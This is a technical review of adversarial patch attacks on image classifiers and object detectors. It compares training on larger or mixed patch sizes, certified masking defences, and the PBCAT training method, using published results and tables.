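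Researchers can use larger patches if they drop the images on which a model fails with a grey patch, but the remaining test set is smaller and easier. Liang and colleagues had only 305 and 366 of 999 street photographs left for two of their models, partly because these models were poor at finding pedestrians even without a patch.

### From undefended detectors to trained models

The white-patch and T-shirt experiments show that enlarging a patch can defeat an undefended detector without hiding much. They can't show how much of a trained model's drop in performance comes from covering. Training should reduce the harm done by the patch's pattern, so covering would account for a larger share of the remaining drop. Undefended detectors also fail at smaller patch sizes. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' attack was nearly at its maximum effect at 5.8% of the image, whereas Wu and colleagues' trained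 face models resisted attack until the patch reached 15% or more, a size at which a blank square would hide much more of the face.

Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained detector lost 21.6 points when attacked with 100 by 100 patches. If covering part of the image took away about 4 points, as it did from the undefended detector, the patch's pattern accounts for roughly 18. The pattern's share could be quite different in a stronger model, since this one had gained little protection from its training.

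*IPG* tests a patch-trained detector with noise and adversarial patches. Before training, the detector missed 52.5% of objects with noise patches and 62.1% with adversarial ones. After training, it missed 17.8% with noise patches and 58.8% with adversarial patches made against the new model. These rates include objects the detector would miss without any patch. At face value, the results suggest that training removed much of the harm from covering objects but almost none of the harm from new patterns. But the trained detector's AP was 75.5 with the patches it had trained on and only 46.8 on clean images. A patch should not make detection that much easier, so those two AP tests probably used different images, and the comparison with noise may have the same problem.

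For classifiers, the missing measurement would take little compute. Testing each of Wu and colleagues' face models on their 922 validation photographs, with a grey square at each of the five sizes, takes 4,610 passes through the network and no patch optimisation. If accuracy stayed near 90% with a grey square covering 25% of the photograph, the patch's pattern would account for most of the drop to between 24% and 44%. If accuracy fell to 50%, covering part of the photograph would account for at least half of the drop.

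## The case for training on larger patches or a mix of sizes

If a model trained on 8 by 8 patches fails against 16 by 16 ones, an obvious remedy is to train it on 16 by 16 patches, or on several sizes up to that. Training can't recover what a large patch hides, but it might reduce the harm the patch's pattern does. The logical case for training this way would be strong if the training attack always found the worst patch, but real attacks don't. No published study seems to have compared the same model trained on one patch size and on a mix of sizes, so most of the evidence is indirect.

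### What perfect training would guarantee

The argument goes as follows:

1. An image-specific patch can do anything that a smaller patch inside it can do, because it can copy the original pixels around the smaller one.
2. A model that withstands every patch of the largest size therefore withstands every smaller patch as well.
3. A mix of sizes up to the same maximum adds no new threat. It only changes how often the model meets easy and hard cases.

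Let R_s(w) be the average worst-case loss of a model with weights w against patches of size s, and let w_s be the weights that minimise it. If S is the largest size and we leave aside the clean-image term in the training objective, then for every smaller s

R_s(w_s) ≤ R_s(w_S) ≤ R_S(w_S)

The benefit of training at S is that the model does at least as well against small patches as against large ones (the right-hand inequality). The drawback is that a model trained on small patches does at least as well against them as the model trained at S, and may do much better (the left-hand inequality).

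Training for larger patches can greatly weaken protection against smaller ones. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists results for interval bound propagation, an early certified defence that trains a separate network for each patch size. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for patches covering 0.4% of the image classifies 65.8% of clean images correctly and provably withstands the attack on 51.9%. For patches covering 2.4%, the figures are 47.8% and 30.8%. No model can be right more often under a worst-case attack than on clean images, so the second network can't exceed 47.8% against the small patches, while the first gets at least 51.9%. The loss would probably be smaller in ordinary patch training, which doesn't have to make its robustness provable.

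Training on a mix of sizes replaces R_S with a weighted average over sizes, with each size weighted by its share of the training patches. This gives a weaker guarantee for the largest size. If training uses five sizes equally often and reduces the average robust error to 10%, the error at the largest size could still be 50% if there were no errors at the other four.

The share of large patches in training depends on how their sizes are drawn. Gittings and colleagues scaled their training patches to between 1% and 25% of the image but don't say how they drew the sizes. If they drew the edge length evenly, about 13% of the patches covered more than a fifth of the image. If they drew the area evenly, 21% did.

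Training a detector also requires choosing what share of objects carry a patch. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* warns that if this share is too high, the detector treats the patch as part of the object and raises more false alarms. A fair test of mixed sizes should keep this share constant.

### Short attacks, universal patches and small networks

With a real training attack, a model trained on 16 by 16 patches may never be exposed to anything like an 8 by 8 patch. The attack would have to produce a patch that was harmful in one corner and matched the original image everywhere else, which is unlikely when the search starts from noise and changes all 768 colour values at once. The model learns to handle large blocks of strange texture but may not learn to handle small ones.

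The limited evidence suggests that models trained on larger patches also hold up against smaller ones. Wu and colleagues' face models, trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image, kept at least 97.5% accuracy against patches covering 5%. However, the test used a fairly weak universal attack and did not include a model trained on 5% patches for comparison.

Training with a short attack can also fail against patches of the size used in training. When Metzen and colleagues used image-specific training with five attack steps per update, the model had 6% accuracy under attack. Their own method, which starts the attack from stored patches, reached 53% with five steps and 45% with one. A random search without gradients gave the same ranking, with 56.9% accuracy for their method and 22.9% for image-specific training, so misleading gradients don't explain the difference.

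Training with better starting points took about two days on one graphics processor, only an hour more than with ordinary patch attacks. Better starting points might make it practical to train on larger patches, where the search has more values to set, but Metzen and colleagues trained their classifiers only on 24 by 24 patches.

Universal patches can't copy the pixels around them, so training on only the largest ones wouldn't guarantee robustness to smaller ones. This is a reason to mix sizes. Perfect training against image-specific patches would cover the smaller universal patches too, and Rao and colleagues argue, citing earlier experiments, that image-specific training does improve robustness to universal patches.

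Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) got far better results with a short training attack than the 6% accuracy of the five-step classifier above. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, they trained a detector that combines four successive video frames, making a new patch for each frame sequence in five steps. They then attacked it with a universal patch. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, the training raised average precision for cars under attack from 13.62 to 52.18 but lowered the clean score from 74.82 to 66.47. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, it raised precision under attack from 6.20 to 61.89 without lowering the clean score. But the patch covered only about 1% of the image, compared with 14% for the classifier, and they didn't test a comparable range of attack settings.

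Limited capacity is a separate problem that even a perfect attack wouldn't solve, because one set of weights has to handle clean images, small patches and large ones. When a large patch hides everything that identifies the object, the image no longer contains enough information to determine the label. The network can lower its loss on such images only by guessing or memorising, which may use up capacity that would have helped with easier cases.

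### Pixel noise raised in stages

The closest measured analogy comes from pixel-noise training, where strength is how far each pixel value may move on a scale from 0 to 255. Wu and colleagues made no progress when they trained directly at strength 16. Training worked when they started at strength 4 and continued from the resulting model at 8, then 16, then 32.

The table shows accuracy in percent on 470 face photographs under a 20-step noise attack.

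| Final training strength | No attack | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.94 | 44.04 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 97.45 | 94.68 | 85.74 | 46.60 | 5.11 |
| 8 | 96.17 | 93.19 | 88.94 | 69.36 | 9.57 |
| 16 | 90.64 | 88.08 | 83.83 | 73.62 | 35.96 |
| 32 | 80.85 | 76.17 | 74.04 | 63.82 | 43.62 |

Training beyond the strength of the expected attack helps here. At test strengths 4, 8 and 16, the model trained at twice the test strength performs best. Training at more than twice the test strength does harm. At test strength 8, the model trained at 32 is about 10 points worse than the one trained at 16. Clean accuracy also falls with every stage, from 97.45% to 80.85%. This is the trade-off in the inequality above, since the model trained for the strongest attack also protects against weaker ones, but not as well as a model trained closer to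 their strength.

The gain from the last stage is the least certain. At strength 16 it is 36 more photographs out of 470, and some of that gain could be chance. The attack may also be too short. The model trained at strength 8 scored 31.49% against a 7-step attack and 9.57% against a 20-step one, so more than 20 steps might lower the other figures too.

On traffic signs, the last stage lowered accuracy. The model trained at strength 32 classified only 65.63% of clean signs correctly, and it did worse than the model trained at strength 16 at every test strength. At test strength 16, it scored 36.49%, compared with 54.01% for the model trained at 16. The sign network is much smaller than the face network, which fits the concern about capacity. But the sign images are only 32 pixels wide, so strong noise may leave less to recognise.

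Staging clearly improved clean accuracy. At strength 8, where direct training also worked, the staged face model classified 96.84% of clean validation photographs correctly and the directly trained one 66.54%. Staged models go through more training in total, which may explain part of the difference. However, Wu and colleagues found the staged models far less robust than the directly trained ones against adversarial eyeglass frames. Staging may therefore have preserved clean accuracy partly by giving up protection against attacks that cover part of the image.

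These results may not carry over to patches. Noise of strength 16 moves each pixel by about 6% of its range, and the face stays visible. A patch that grows from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 hides four times as much of the picture, and no training schedule can recover the hidden part.

Stronger noise lets the attacker change each value more, but the number of values stays the same. A larger patch has more values to set, longer edges and fewer possible positions, so training against small patches may be less useful preparation for it.

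It's also unclear whether patch training needs to start with small patches and enlarge them. Wu and colleagues trained directly on rectangles covering 10% of a face without trouble, and Metzen and colleagues trained directly on patches covering 14% of the image. Starting small looks more promising for detectors, where it might avoid the training failure that Li and colleagues ran into with large patches.

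### Patch training that varies the size

*Vax-a-Net* is the clearest example of a classifier trained on many patch sizes. A second network generates a 64 by 64 patch in under a second. The program trims the patch to a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, rescales it and places it anywhere in the image. The generator is trained alone at first, and then training alternates between it and the classifier.

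Gittings and colleagues tested the classifiers with patches optimised in the usual way, either on the undefended model or on the trained one. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images still classified correctly at two patch sizes.

| Network | 10%, patch made on undefended model | 25%, patch made on undefended model | 10%, patch made on trained model | 25%, patch made on trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
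| VGG-19 | 64.2 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 14.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 68.4 | 54.1 | 51.3 | 23.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 35.0 |

The mixed sizes certainly didn't prevent training from working. Without it, none of the three networks exceeded 10% accuracy at either size.

Gittings and colleagues suggest that the steep fall between 10% and 25% may occur because large patches hide important parts of the object, but this can account for only part of it. At 25%, both kinds of patch cover the same share of the image at random positions, yet VGG-19 scores 49.5% against one and 14.7% against the other, so the 35-point difference must come from the pattern. The training therefore left a large weakness at the top of its size range, perhaps because the generator's patches were weaker than optimised ones or because large patches were too rare.

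The experiment can't show whether training on a mix of sizes works better than training on one size, because it has no VGG-19 trained only on 10% patches or only on 25% patches. It also doesn't test patches larger than 25%, so it doesn't show how the model performs against patches larger than those it was trained on.

Detector studies have varied size even less. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared patches 31, 51 and 71 pixels wide on an undefended detector, found that the largest did the most harm, and used only that size from then on, including in training. They didn't test the trained detector against the other two sizes. Training each defended model took five times as long as training an undefended one. A faster version reused patches made for the undefended detector and added almost no time, but on nuScenes, with cars and pedestrians together, it scored 9.13 under attack, compared with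 17.95 for the full method.

*IPG* places patches covering 25 to 30% of the image, so the largest has only 1.2 times the area of the smallest. The paper argues that varying size and shape makes patch generation and training take considerably longer. The extra time matters for universal patches made in advance, which took about 4.5 hours each with *IPG* and 49 with a conventional method. It matters less when the program makes new image-specific patches during training, because a pass through the network takes the same time whatever the patch size. Drawing a random size for every batch would then add almost no time, unless the larger patches needed more steps.

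Work on other vision tasks doesn't fill the gap. For segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) tests patches from 100 to 175 pixels wide. The defence lowers the attacker's score by roughly 10 to 20% across its settings, but it does this by changing how the network distributes its attention, and the size test doesn't involve training on patches of mixed sizes.

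Closer evidence comes from depth estimation, which predicts how far away things are from a single picture. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), Cheng, Han and colleagues limit how many pixels of an object the training attack may change. They place the object at random distances and angles, so the attacked region varies in size on the image. With a tenth of the object's area changed, this training cut the average error from 6.08 metres to 0.25. An earlier version, *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023), reports errors of about 0.25 to 0.27 metres for a tenth of the area and 0.35 to 0.36 for a fifth, so doubling the area added only about 0.1 metres. But the changed pixels don't have to form a patch, and neither paper compares this training with training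 at one fixed distance.

A controlled comparison would need four versions of one classifier: one trained on 8 by 8 patches, one on 16 by 16, one on random sizes between the two, and one on patches that grow in stages from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16. All four should get the same number of weight updates and attack steps. Testing them with the same strong attack at patch sizes from 6 by 6 to 20 by 20 would show how much each gains against large patches and loses against small ones.

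### Large, small and mixed blank masks

Saha and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, but with blank masks instead of adversarial patches. They wanted to improve *PatchCleanser*, which checks the classifier's answers under pairs of masks. They trained classifiers on pictures with two masks, using large masks (100 by 100 pixels, 20% of the image), small ones (69 by 69, 9.5%) or both. They placed the masks either at random grid positions or at the positions that raised the loss most, which they approximated with a step-by-step search.

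The table shows certified accuracy for a ResNet on ImageNet and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. "Large" and "small" in the column headings describe the masks used for certification.

| Training masks | ImageNet, large | ImageNet, small | SVHN, large | SVHN, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, large only | 45.2 | 49.1 | 43.2 | 55.7 |
| Random, small only | 42.5 | 49.0 | 33.9 | 50.4 |
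| Random, both sizes | 45.1 | 50.3 | 42.8 | 56.7 |
| Worst position, large only | 51.6 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| Worst position, small only | 50.0 | 57.6 | 52.7 | 69.5 |
| Worst position, both sizes | 51.2 | 56.6 | 54.5 | 67.5 |

With random positions, training on large masks is at least as good as training on small ones, even when certification uses small masks. This is probably because small masks at random positions often miss the object, so the classifier learns little from them. When the search places masks where they do the most harm, training on small masks gives the best results against small masks, by 5 points on SVHN. The theory predicts this loss from training on larger masks only when the training attack is strong, and here it appears only with the stronger search.

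Training on both mask sizes never scored more than 2 points below training on the better single size. Saha and colleagues also found that it helped with masks of two intermediate sizes that the classifier hadn't seen in training. This is the best available evidence for mixing sizes, but some of the benefit may come from extra examples, since the mixed versions train on two masked copies of each picture. Blank masks also test only how well a model copes with missing information, while a mix of adversarial patches would have to teach it to resist harmful patterns as well.

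### Certified defences and the declared size

Certified masking defences make the same choice explicit, because their proofs require a maximum patch size set in advance. *PatchCleanser*'s large masks show why the guarantee stops at that size. On a 224-pixel image, three masks in a row start at pixels 0, 62 and 124, and each is 100 pixels wide. A patch 39 pixels wide (3% of the image) always fits inside one of them. A 40-pixel patch that starts at pixel 61 doesn't fit inside either nearby mask, so the proof no longer applies, although the defence may still give the right answer.

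Declaring a larger size means using larger masks, more masks or both. For k masks per row, an image n pixels wide and a patch p pixels wide, each mask must have a width of at least

(n + (k − 1)(p − 1)) / k, rounded up

With three masks per row, a 64-pixel patch needs masks 117 pixels wide, each hiding 27% of the image. A 112-pixel patch needs 149-pixel masks, each hiding 44%, and the classifier has to classify the image correctly with any two of them applied.

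The other option is to keep the masks small and use more. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CertMask*, also assume a known patch size. To cover every possible patch once with square masks of width M, their layout uses this number of masks:

(n / (M − p), rounded up)²

With 56-pixel masks, a 23-pixel patch requires 49 masks, a 39-pixel patch 196 and a 48-pixel patch 784. The number grows without limit as the patch's width approaches the mask's. The experiments instead used wider masks for larger patches, from 32 pixels for 1% patches to 56 for 3%, and covered each position six times.

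Most tests use small patches. *MRCert* (2026), a recent certified defence, uses patches 16 and 32 pixels wide, or 0.5% and 2% of the image. *PatchCensor* (2021) goes up to 25% but leaves out defences that guarantee the correct label, calling them incapable of handling such large patches, and reports that training hardly converges at large sizes. *PatchCleanser*'s certified accuracy of 20.5% at that size suggests that "incapable" is too strong, although the accuracy is low.

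Even a modest increase in the declared size lowers certified accuracy, but better training can reduce the drop. Saha and colleagues certified a vision transformer on ImageNet with small masks. When the declared size rose from 1% to 3%, certified accuracy fell from 65.2% to 58.1% for the model trained with *PatchCleanser*'s original random masks, and from 65.6% to 62.3% for the model trained with masks of both sizes at their worst positions. Clean accuracy barely changed with size in either case. On the two other networks they tested, the new training reduced the drop in certified accuracy by only about one point.

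## The case for adding faint noise instead of enlarging the patch

In the most direct test of training on larger adversarial patches, Li and colleagues doubled the edge length of the patches used to train a detector, the largest size they tried. The detector's average precision (AP) fell by 15 points against an ordinary patch attack and by 26 points against one kind of adversarial clothing. Their method, PBCAT, keeps the training patches small and adds faint noise to the whole image. The resulting detector resists both patches and clothing better than detectors trained on noise alone or on square patches alone. This is good evidence for combining patches with noise but weak evidence about resistance to larger patches, because no square patch in their tests was larger than the training square.

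### How PBCAT builds a training image

In the notation used earlier, a PBCAT training image is

x′ = x + m d + g

Here d holds the changes that the patch makes, each at most 64/255, and the mask m picks out the pixels it affects. The noise g changes every pixel of the image by up to 4/255. A pixel inside the patch can therefore move by up to 68/255, or 27% of its range. Training runs like this:

1. For each object in the image, the program adds a patch with a probability of 50%. The other objects stay free of patches, which helps the detector remain accurate on ordinary objects.
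2. The patch starts as a square with an edge 0.283 times the diagonal of the bounding box, or 63 pixels in a 100 by 200 box. The program draws its centre at random from a bell curve around the centre of the box.
3. The program runs the image through the detector once, then works backwards to find how the loss responds to each pixel and to each weight.
4. It changes the weights to lower the loss. It also moves each value in d by 8/255 and each value in g by 4/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips both to their limits.
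5. It divides each square into an 8 by 8 grid of sub-patches, averages the size of the gradient in each, and keeps the 32 sub-patches with the highest averages. These make up m.
6. It adds the patches and the noise to the same images and returns to step 3, for eight rounds in all.

Li and colleagues place the square at random so that a detector can't learn to infer the box's position from the patch. But random placement doesn't hide the box's size. The patch's edge is always the same fraction of the box's diagonal, so a detector that can measure the patch can infer the object's size. Patches also appear only on objects during training, so a patch always indicates an object. Both clues would help in tests with square patches but would be missing in tests with clothing. Pasting patches onto empty background and counting false alarms would show whether the detector uses these clues, but the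 paper doesn't report such a test.

### Getting the attack almost for free

PBCAT changes the detector's weights in every round of attack, whereas Rao and colleagues changed them only after 25 rounds. It can do this because the backward pass that improves the attack also supplies the gradient for the weights, a shortcut called free adversarial training. As a result, the detector trains on fewer different images. If the 48 passes through COCO that Li and colleagues report include repeats of the same batch, each image appeared in only six separate batches.

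The saving is largest in pictures with many objects. In an appendix, Li and colleagues count the passes through the network that each method needs for one update. With n objects, k attack steps and t candidate positions per step, the method of Rao and colleagues needs

n × k × (1 + t)

For ten objects, 25 steps and four positions, the older method takes 1,250 passes, compared with one for PBCAT. The factor n probably makes this count higher than it needs to be, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel in the image. A program could improve all ten patches together and would need separate passes only to compare positions.

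Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT on eight GPUs took 44 hours, compared with 34 hours for training on noise alone. For two other detectors, PBCAT took about 50% longer. Li and colleagues attribute the extra time to selecting sub-patches, which their program does on the CPU.

PBCAT also depends on earlier training, because it starts with a backbone, the part of a detector that turns the image into features, that has already had pixel-noise training on ImageNet. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, measured how much this matters for detectors with pixel-noise training. On PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN with an ordinary backbone had an AP of 19.0 when noise of up to 8/255 attacked its labels. With a noise-trained backbone and a different optimiser, the AP was 32.2, and the score on clean images rose from 58.5 to 69.7. Some of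 PBCAT's protection may therefore come from training before the detector saw any patch. There are no PBCAT results for the YOLO detectors because they use custom backbones, and nobody has released noise-trained versions of those.

### Larger training patches

The size test used three Faster R-CNN models that differed in the side length of the training square. All three trained with the noise and kept half of each square. The attacks were adaptive. AdvPatch is the universal patch of Thys and colleagues, applied to photographs of people. AdvTexture covers the clothes of a computer-generated person with a repeating tile, and AdvCaT covers them with a pattern that resembles camouflage. The shares in the table are for a 100 by 200 box, and the last three columns give AP.

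| Edge of the training square | Share of the box | Share altered after selection | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.283 of the diagonal | 20% | 10% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 0.424 of the diagonal | 45% | 22.5% | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 0.566 of the diagonal | 80% | 40% | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that simply enlarging the patch can make training collapse, but the serious losses came only at four times the area, which the paper describes as doubling the patch size because the edge doubles. At 2.25 times the area, shown in the middle row, the detector did slightly better against patches, almost as well against AdvTexture, and 8 points worse against AdvCaT.

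The detector trained with the largest patches still scored higher than one trained on noise alone against AdvPatch (63.4 vs. 56.1) and AdvCaT (43.6 vs. 39.6). It scored lower only against AdvTexture (24.6 vs. 30.5). It also scored higher against AdvCaT than the detector trained with middle-sized patches, which suggests that the results vary by several points for reasons unrelated to patch size. Each row of results appears to come from a single trained model.

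The largest square also fits a person's shape poorly. In a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the square is 126 pixels wide, so about a fifth of it falls on the background even when it is centred.

The size of the sub-patches also changed with the size of the square. Every square in this test had 16 sub-patches, so each sub-patch grew from 16 pixels wide to 24 and then 32. A separate test with the smallest square shows that sub-patch size matters by itself.

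| Attack | AP with 16 sub-patches | AP with 64 sub-patches | AP with one sub-patch per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 78.3 | 77.6 | 67.4 |
| AdvTexture | 50.8 | 60.2 | 20.4 |
| AdvCaT | 46.2 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

Using 16 sub-patches instead of 64 lowers the score by about 10 points on both kinds of clothing, even though the area of the square stays the same. Some of the loss at larger sizes may therefore come from coarser sub-patches. Testing a model with the largest square and 64 sub-patches would have settled this, because its sub-patches would be the same width as those in the first row of the size test.

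### Why the largest patches may have failed

Li and colleagues guess that a large patch may corrupt so much of the object that little is left to learn from, or that the network may lack the capacity to cope with such patches.

Their own results count against the first guess, that lost information is the main problem. The training patch shifts the colours underneath it by at most a quarter of their range, so much of the object should still show through, and even the largest patch leaves 60% of the box uncovered. In another test, they kept the 64 sub-patches and the smallest square but retained 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50%, which raised the altered share of a 100 by 200 box from 10% to 14%. AP fell from 60.2 to 19.0 against AdvTexture and from 77.6 to 63.0 against AdvPatch. The model trained with the middle-sized square altered 22.5% of the box but scored 49.1 and 80.4. If lost information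 were the main problem, that model should have done worse than the one that altered 14%.

A person also remains easy to detect when a pattern hides all of their clothing, as the random textures in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* showed. This evidence covers only people, but PBCAT trains on 80 categories, and a cup or a bird may have fewer identifying parts left visible when a patch covers its middle.

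The guess about capacity is harder to judge. If it is right, a larger network should cope better with large patches, and the small network should lose accuracy on clean images as the training patches grow. But the size test used only one network, and the paper gives no clean-image scores for the three models. With the standard patches, the full method lowered clean AP for people only from 96.2 to 95.4, so the network wasn't obviously short of capacity at that patch size.

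A third possibility is that the largest patches were simply too strong a training attack. For small changes, an attacker who may move each pixel in a region by up to c can raise the loss by roughly

c × (sum of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over the pixels in the region)

If the loss were equally sensitive to every pixel in the box, this would be proportional to c times the share of the box that the attack alters. In units of 1/255, that product is 6.4 for the smallest patch, 14.4 for the middle one and 25.6 for the largest. It is 4 for the faint noise, which covers the whole box at a strength of 4. The approximation is crude for changes as large as 64/255, but it shows that the size test increased the attack's strength as well as its area. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with strong pixel noise and solved it by building up to that noise in stages.

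Training one more model could separate the effect of the patch's area from that of its strength. The model would train on the largest square, with the limit on each pixel cut from 64/255 to 16/255, which brings the estimate back to 6.4. If it did well, the size of the patch would not have been the problem. PBCAT's noise trades strength for area to a much greater degree, covering the entire image at a sixteenth of the patch's strength. Seen this way, the method does train on large attacked areas and avoids only attacks that are both large and strong.

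### What the noise adds and what the selection adds

The next table combines the component test with results from elsewhere in the paper. All the models are versions of Faster R-CNN.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
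| Random half of each square, and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Half with the largest gradients, and noise | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone did not help the detector here, even against patches. It scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector. This is surprising, because patch training usually helped a good deal in the classifier studies, but it doesn't show that patch training fails in general. The training attack was short, and a short attack had also left one of Metzen and colleagues' classifiers with almost no robustness. The training patches could also change each pixel by only a quarter of its range, while AdvPatch has no such limit. A longer and stronger training attack might have given a much better baseline.

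Adding noise to the square patches raised AP against AdvPatch by 37 points, the largest gain against patches from any single component. Against clothing, the detector trained on both square patches and noise scored 6 points lower than the noise-only detector on AdvTexture and 20 points lower on AdvCaT. So the square patches improved protection against patches but weakened it against clothing. The noise-only detector is an earlier release by the same group, and other differences in its training may account for part of these effects.

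Selection by gradient turned that loss into a gain, adding at least 35 points against each kind of clothing and 5 against AdvPatch. It also halves the altered area and breaks up the square, and either change might help regardless of the gradients. The model with a random half tests this. Against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, a random half did worse than the whole square, so the improvement must come from the gradients. Against AdvCaT, a random half brought 27 of the 37 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from the smaller or more scattered patch.

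The noise is only part of what makes PBCAT resist adversarial clothing. Without the selection step, a detector trained on the same noise and on squares of the same outer size scored 24.9 and 19.5.

The full method scores 60.2 against AdvTexture in the main comparison but 63.3 in the tests of components and of random selection, although its scores against the other two attacks are the same throughout. The 3-point gap doesn't change any of these conclusions, but it does suggest that differences of that size elsewhere in the paper mean little.

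### Other defences and other detectors

Li and colleagues compared PBCAT with ten defences that don't use adversarial training, such as blanking out suspicious regions or clipping unusual features. A filter called Jedi did best of these against AdvPatch, scoring 64.4, but none of the ten scored above 6.0 against either kind of clothing. An older form of pixel-noise training, without the noise-trained backbone, scored 34.5 against AdvCaT but only 1.4 against AdvTexture.

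They also trained FCOS and the transformer-based detector DN-DETR. For both, the edge of the training square was 0.2 of the diagonal and the limit on each pixel was 32/255. The table also includes a fourth attack, PGDPatch, which optimises a patch for every object in an image over 200 steps and covers all 80 COCO categories.

| Detector and training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
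| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, noise only | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS, ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, noise only | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, noise only | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

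PBCAT has the highest score in every column for all three detectors, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on one detector design. Its size varies a lot, however. On FCOS, PBCAT scores 28 points higher than noise training against AdvPatch, a lead the paper emphasizes. But noise training had made FCOS much worse against that attack, and PBCAT beats the undefended FCOS by only 4 points. On DN-DETR, noise alone gave no protection against adversarial clothing, so faint noise over a large area doesn't reliably prepare a detector for strong patterns over a large area.

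PGDPatch, the image-specific attack, is the least favourable to PBCAT. PBCAT's lead over noise training is 7 points on Faster R-CNN but only about 1 point each on FCOS and DN-DETR. For those two detectors, adding patches to the training did almost nothing against small patches optimised for each image, although it helped considerably against universal ones.

### No test with a larger square patch

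AdvPatch normally has an edge of 0.2 of the box's diagonal, which gives it half the area of the square that PBCAT uses to train Faster R-CNN. The program keeps only some of that square's sub-patches, so the training patch and AdvPatch alter about the same area. PGDPatch is smaller, with an edge of 0.141 of the diagonal, and covers 5% of a 100 by 200 box. The good results against patches therefore come from test patches that alter about as much area as the training patches, or less. AdvPatch is stronger than the training patches, however, because it can set its pixels to any printable colour.

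The evidence about larger areas comes entirely from clothing, which also bends with the body and has a different shape. Both clothing attacks also restrict the attacker, since AdvTexture must repeat a tile and AdvCaT must look like camouflage. When the attacker could set every part of the texture freely, a detector with pixel-noise training had an AP of 5.97, far below the 30.5 and 39.6 in the table above. Nobody seems to have tried that attack on PBCAT. A free texture can copy any camouflage pattern on the same clothes, so PBCAT's true worst-case score under that attack can't be higher than under AdvCaT and could be much lower.

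The 2026 study *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, by a group that overlaps with PBCAT's, attacks Faster R-CNN with AdvTshirt, a patch on the front of a shirt that covers more of the person than AdvPatch does. The PBCAT tests don't include this kind of patch. The study's defence combines pixel-noise training with a filter and uses no patches in training.

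| Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Noise only | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Filter and noise | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Noise training raised AP by 18 points against the smaller patch, AdvPatch, but by less than 1 against the larger one, AdvTshirt. This is a clear reason not to expect faint noise alone to protect a detector from large patches. The shirt patch also stretches with the fabric, so size may not explain the whole difference. YOLOv8 with noise training even scored slightly higher against AdvTshirt than against AdvPatch, although its clean AP was only 66.25. The study doesn't include PBCAT, so its performance against AdvTshirt is unknown.

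Adding the filter to the noise makes it competitive with PBCAT. The filter separates the image into detail at several scales and blurs regions where the detail is unusually strong. The two studies' scores for the noise-only detector differ by less than 2 points on the three attacks they share, so their results can be roughly compared. The filter and noise together score about 10 points higher than PBCAT against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, and about 2 points lower against AdvCaT.

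The theoretical argument for this combination has a gap that matters for large patches. The paper proves that small pixel changes produce weak detail, but its argument relies on the converse, that a pattern weak enough to escape the filter must also change each pixel only a little, so that noise training can counter it. A patch of one flat colour can change every pixel a great deal and contains no detail except at its edges. A larger patch gives the attacker more room for such smooth patterns. One of the adaptive attacks did penalise detail, and AP was still 88.00 against AdvPatch, but the paper reports that comparison only for the smaller patch.

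### Videos and later work

Li and colleagues also ran PBCAT on four videos of people in real adversarial clothes, and it detected the wearers in most frames. These videos are weak evidence of what the patches add to the training, since a detector trained with noise alone had APs of 99.01 and 100.00 on videos of the same two kinds of clothing in the 2026 study. It did so well because the clothes were made to fool an undefended detector, and a hard test would need clothes made against PBCAT itself.

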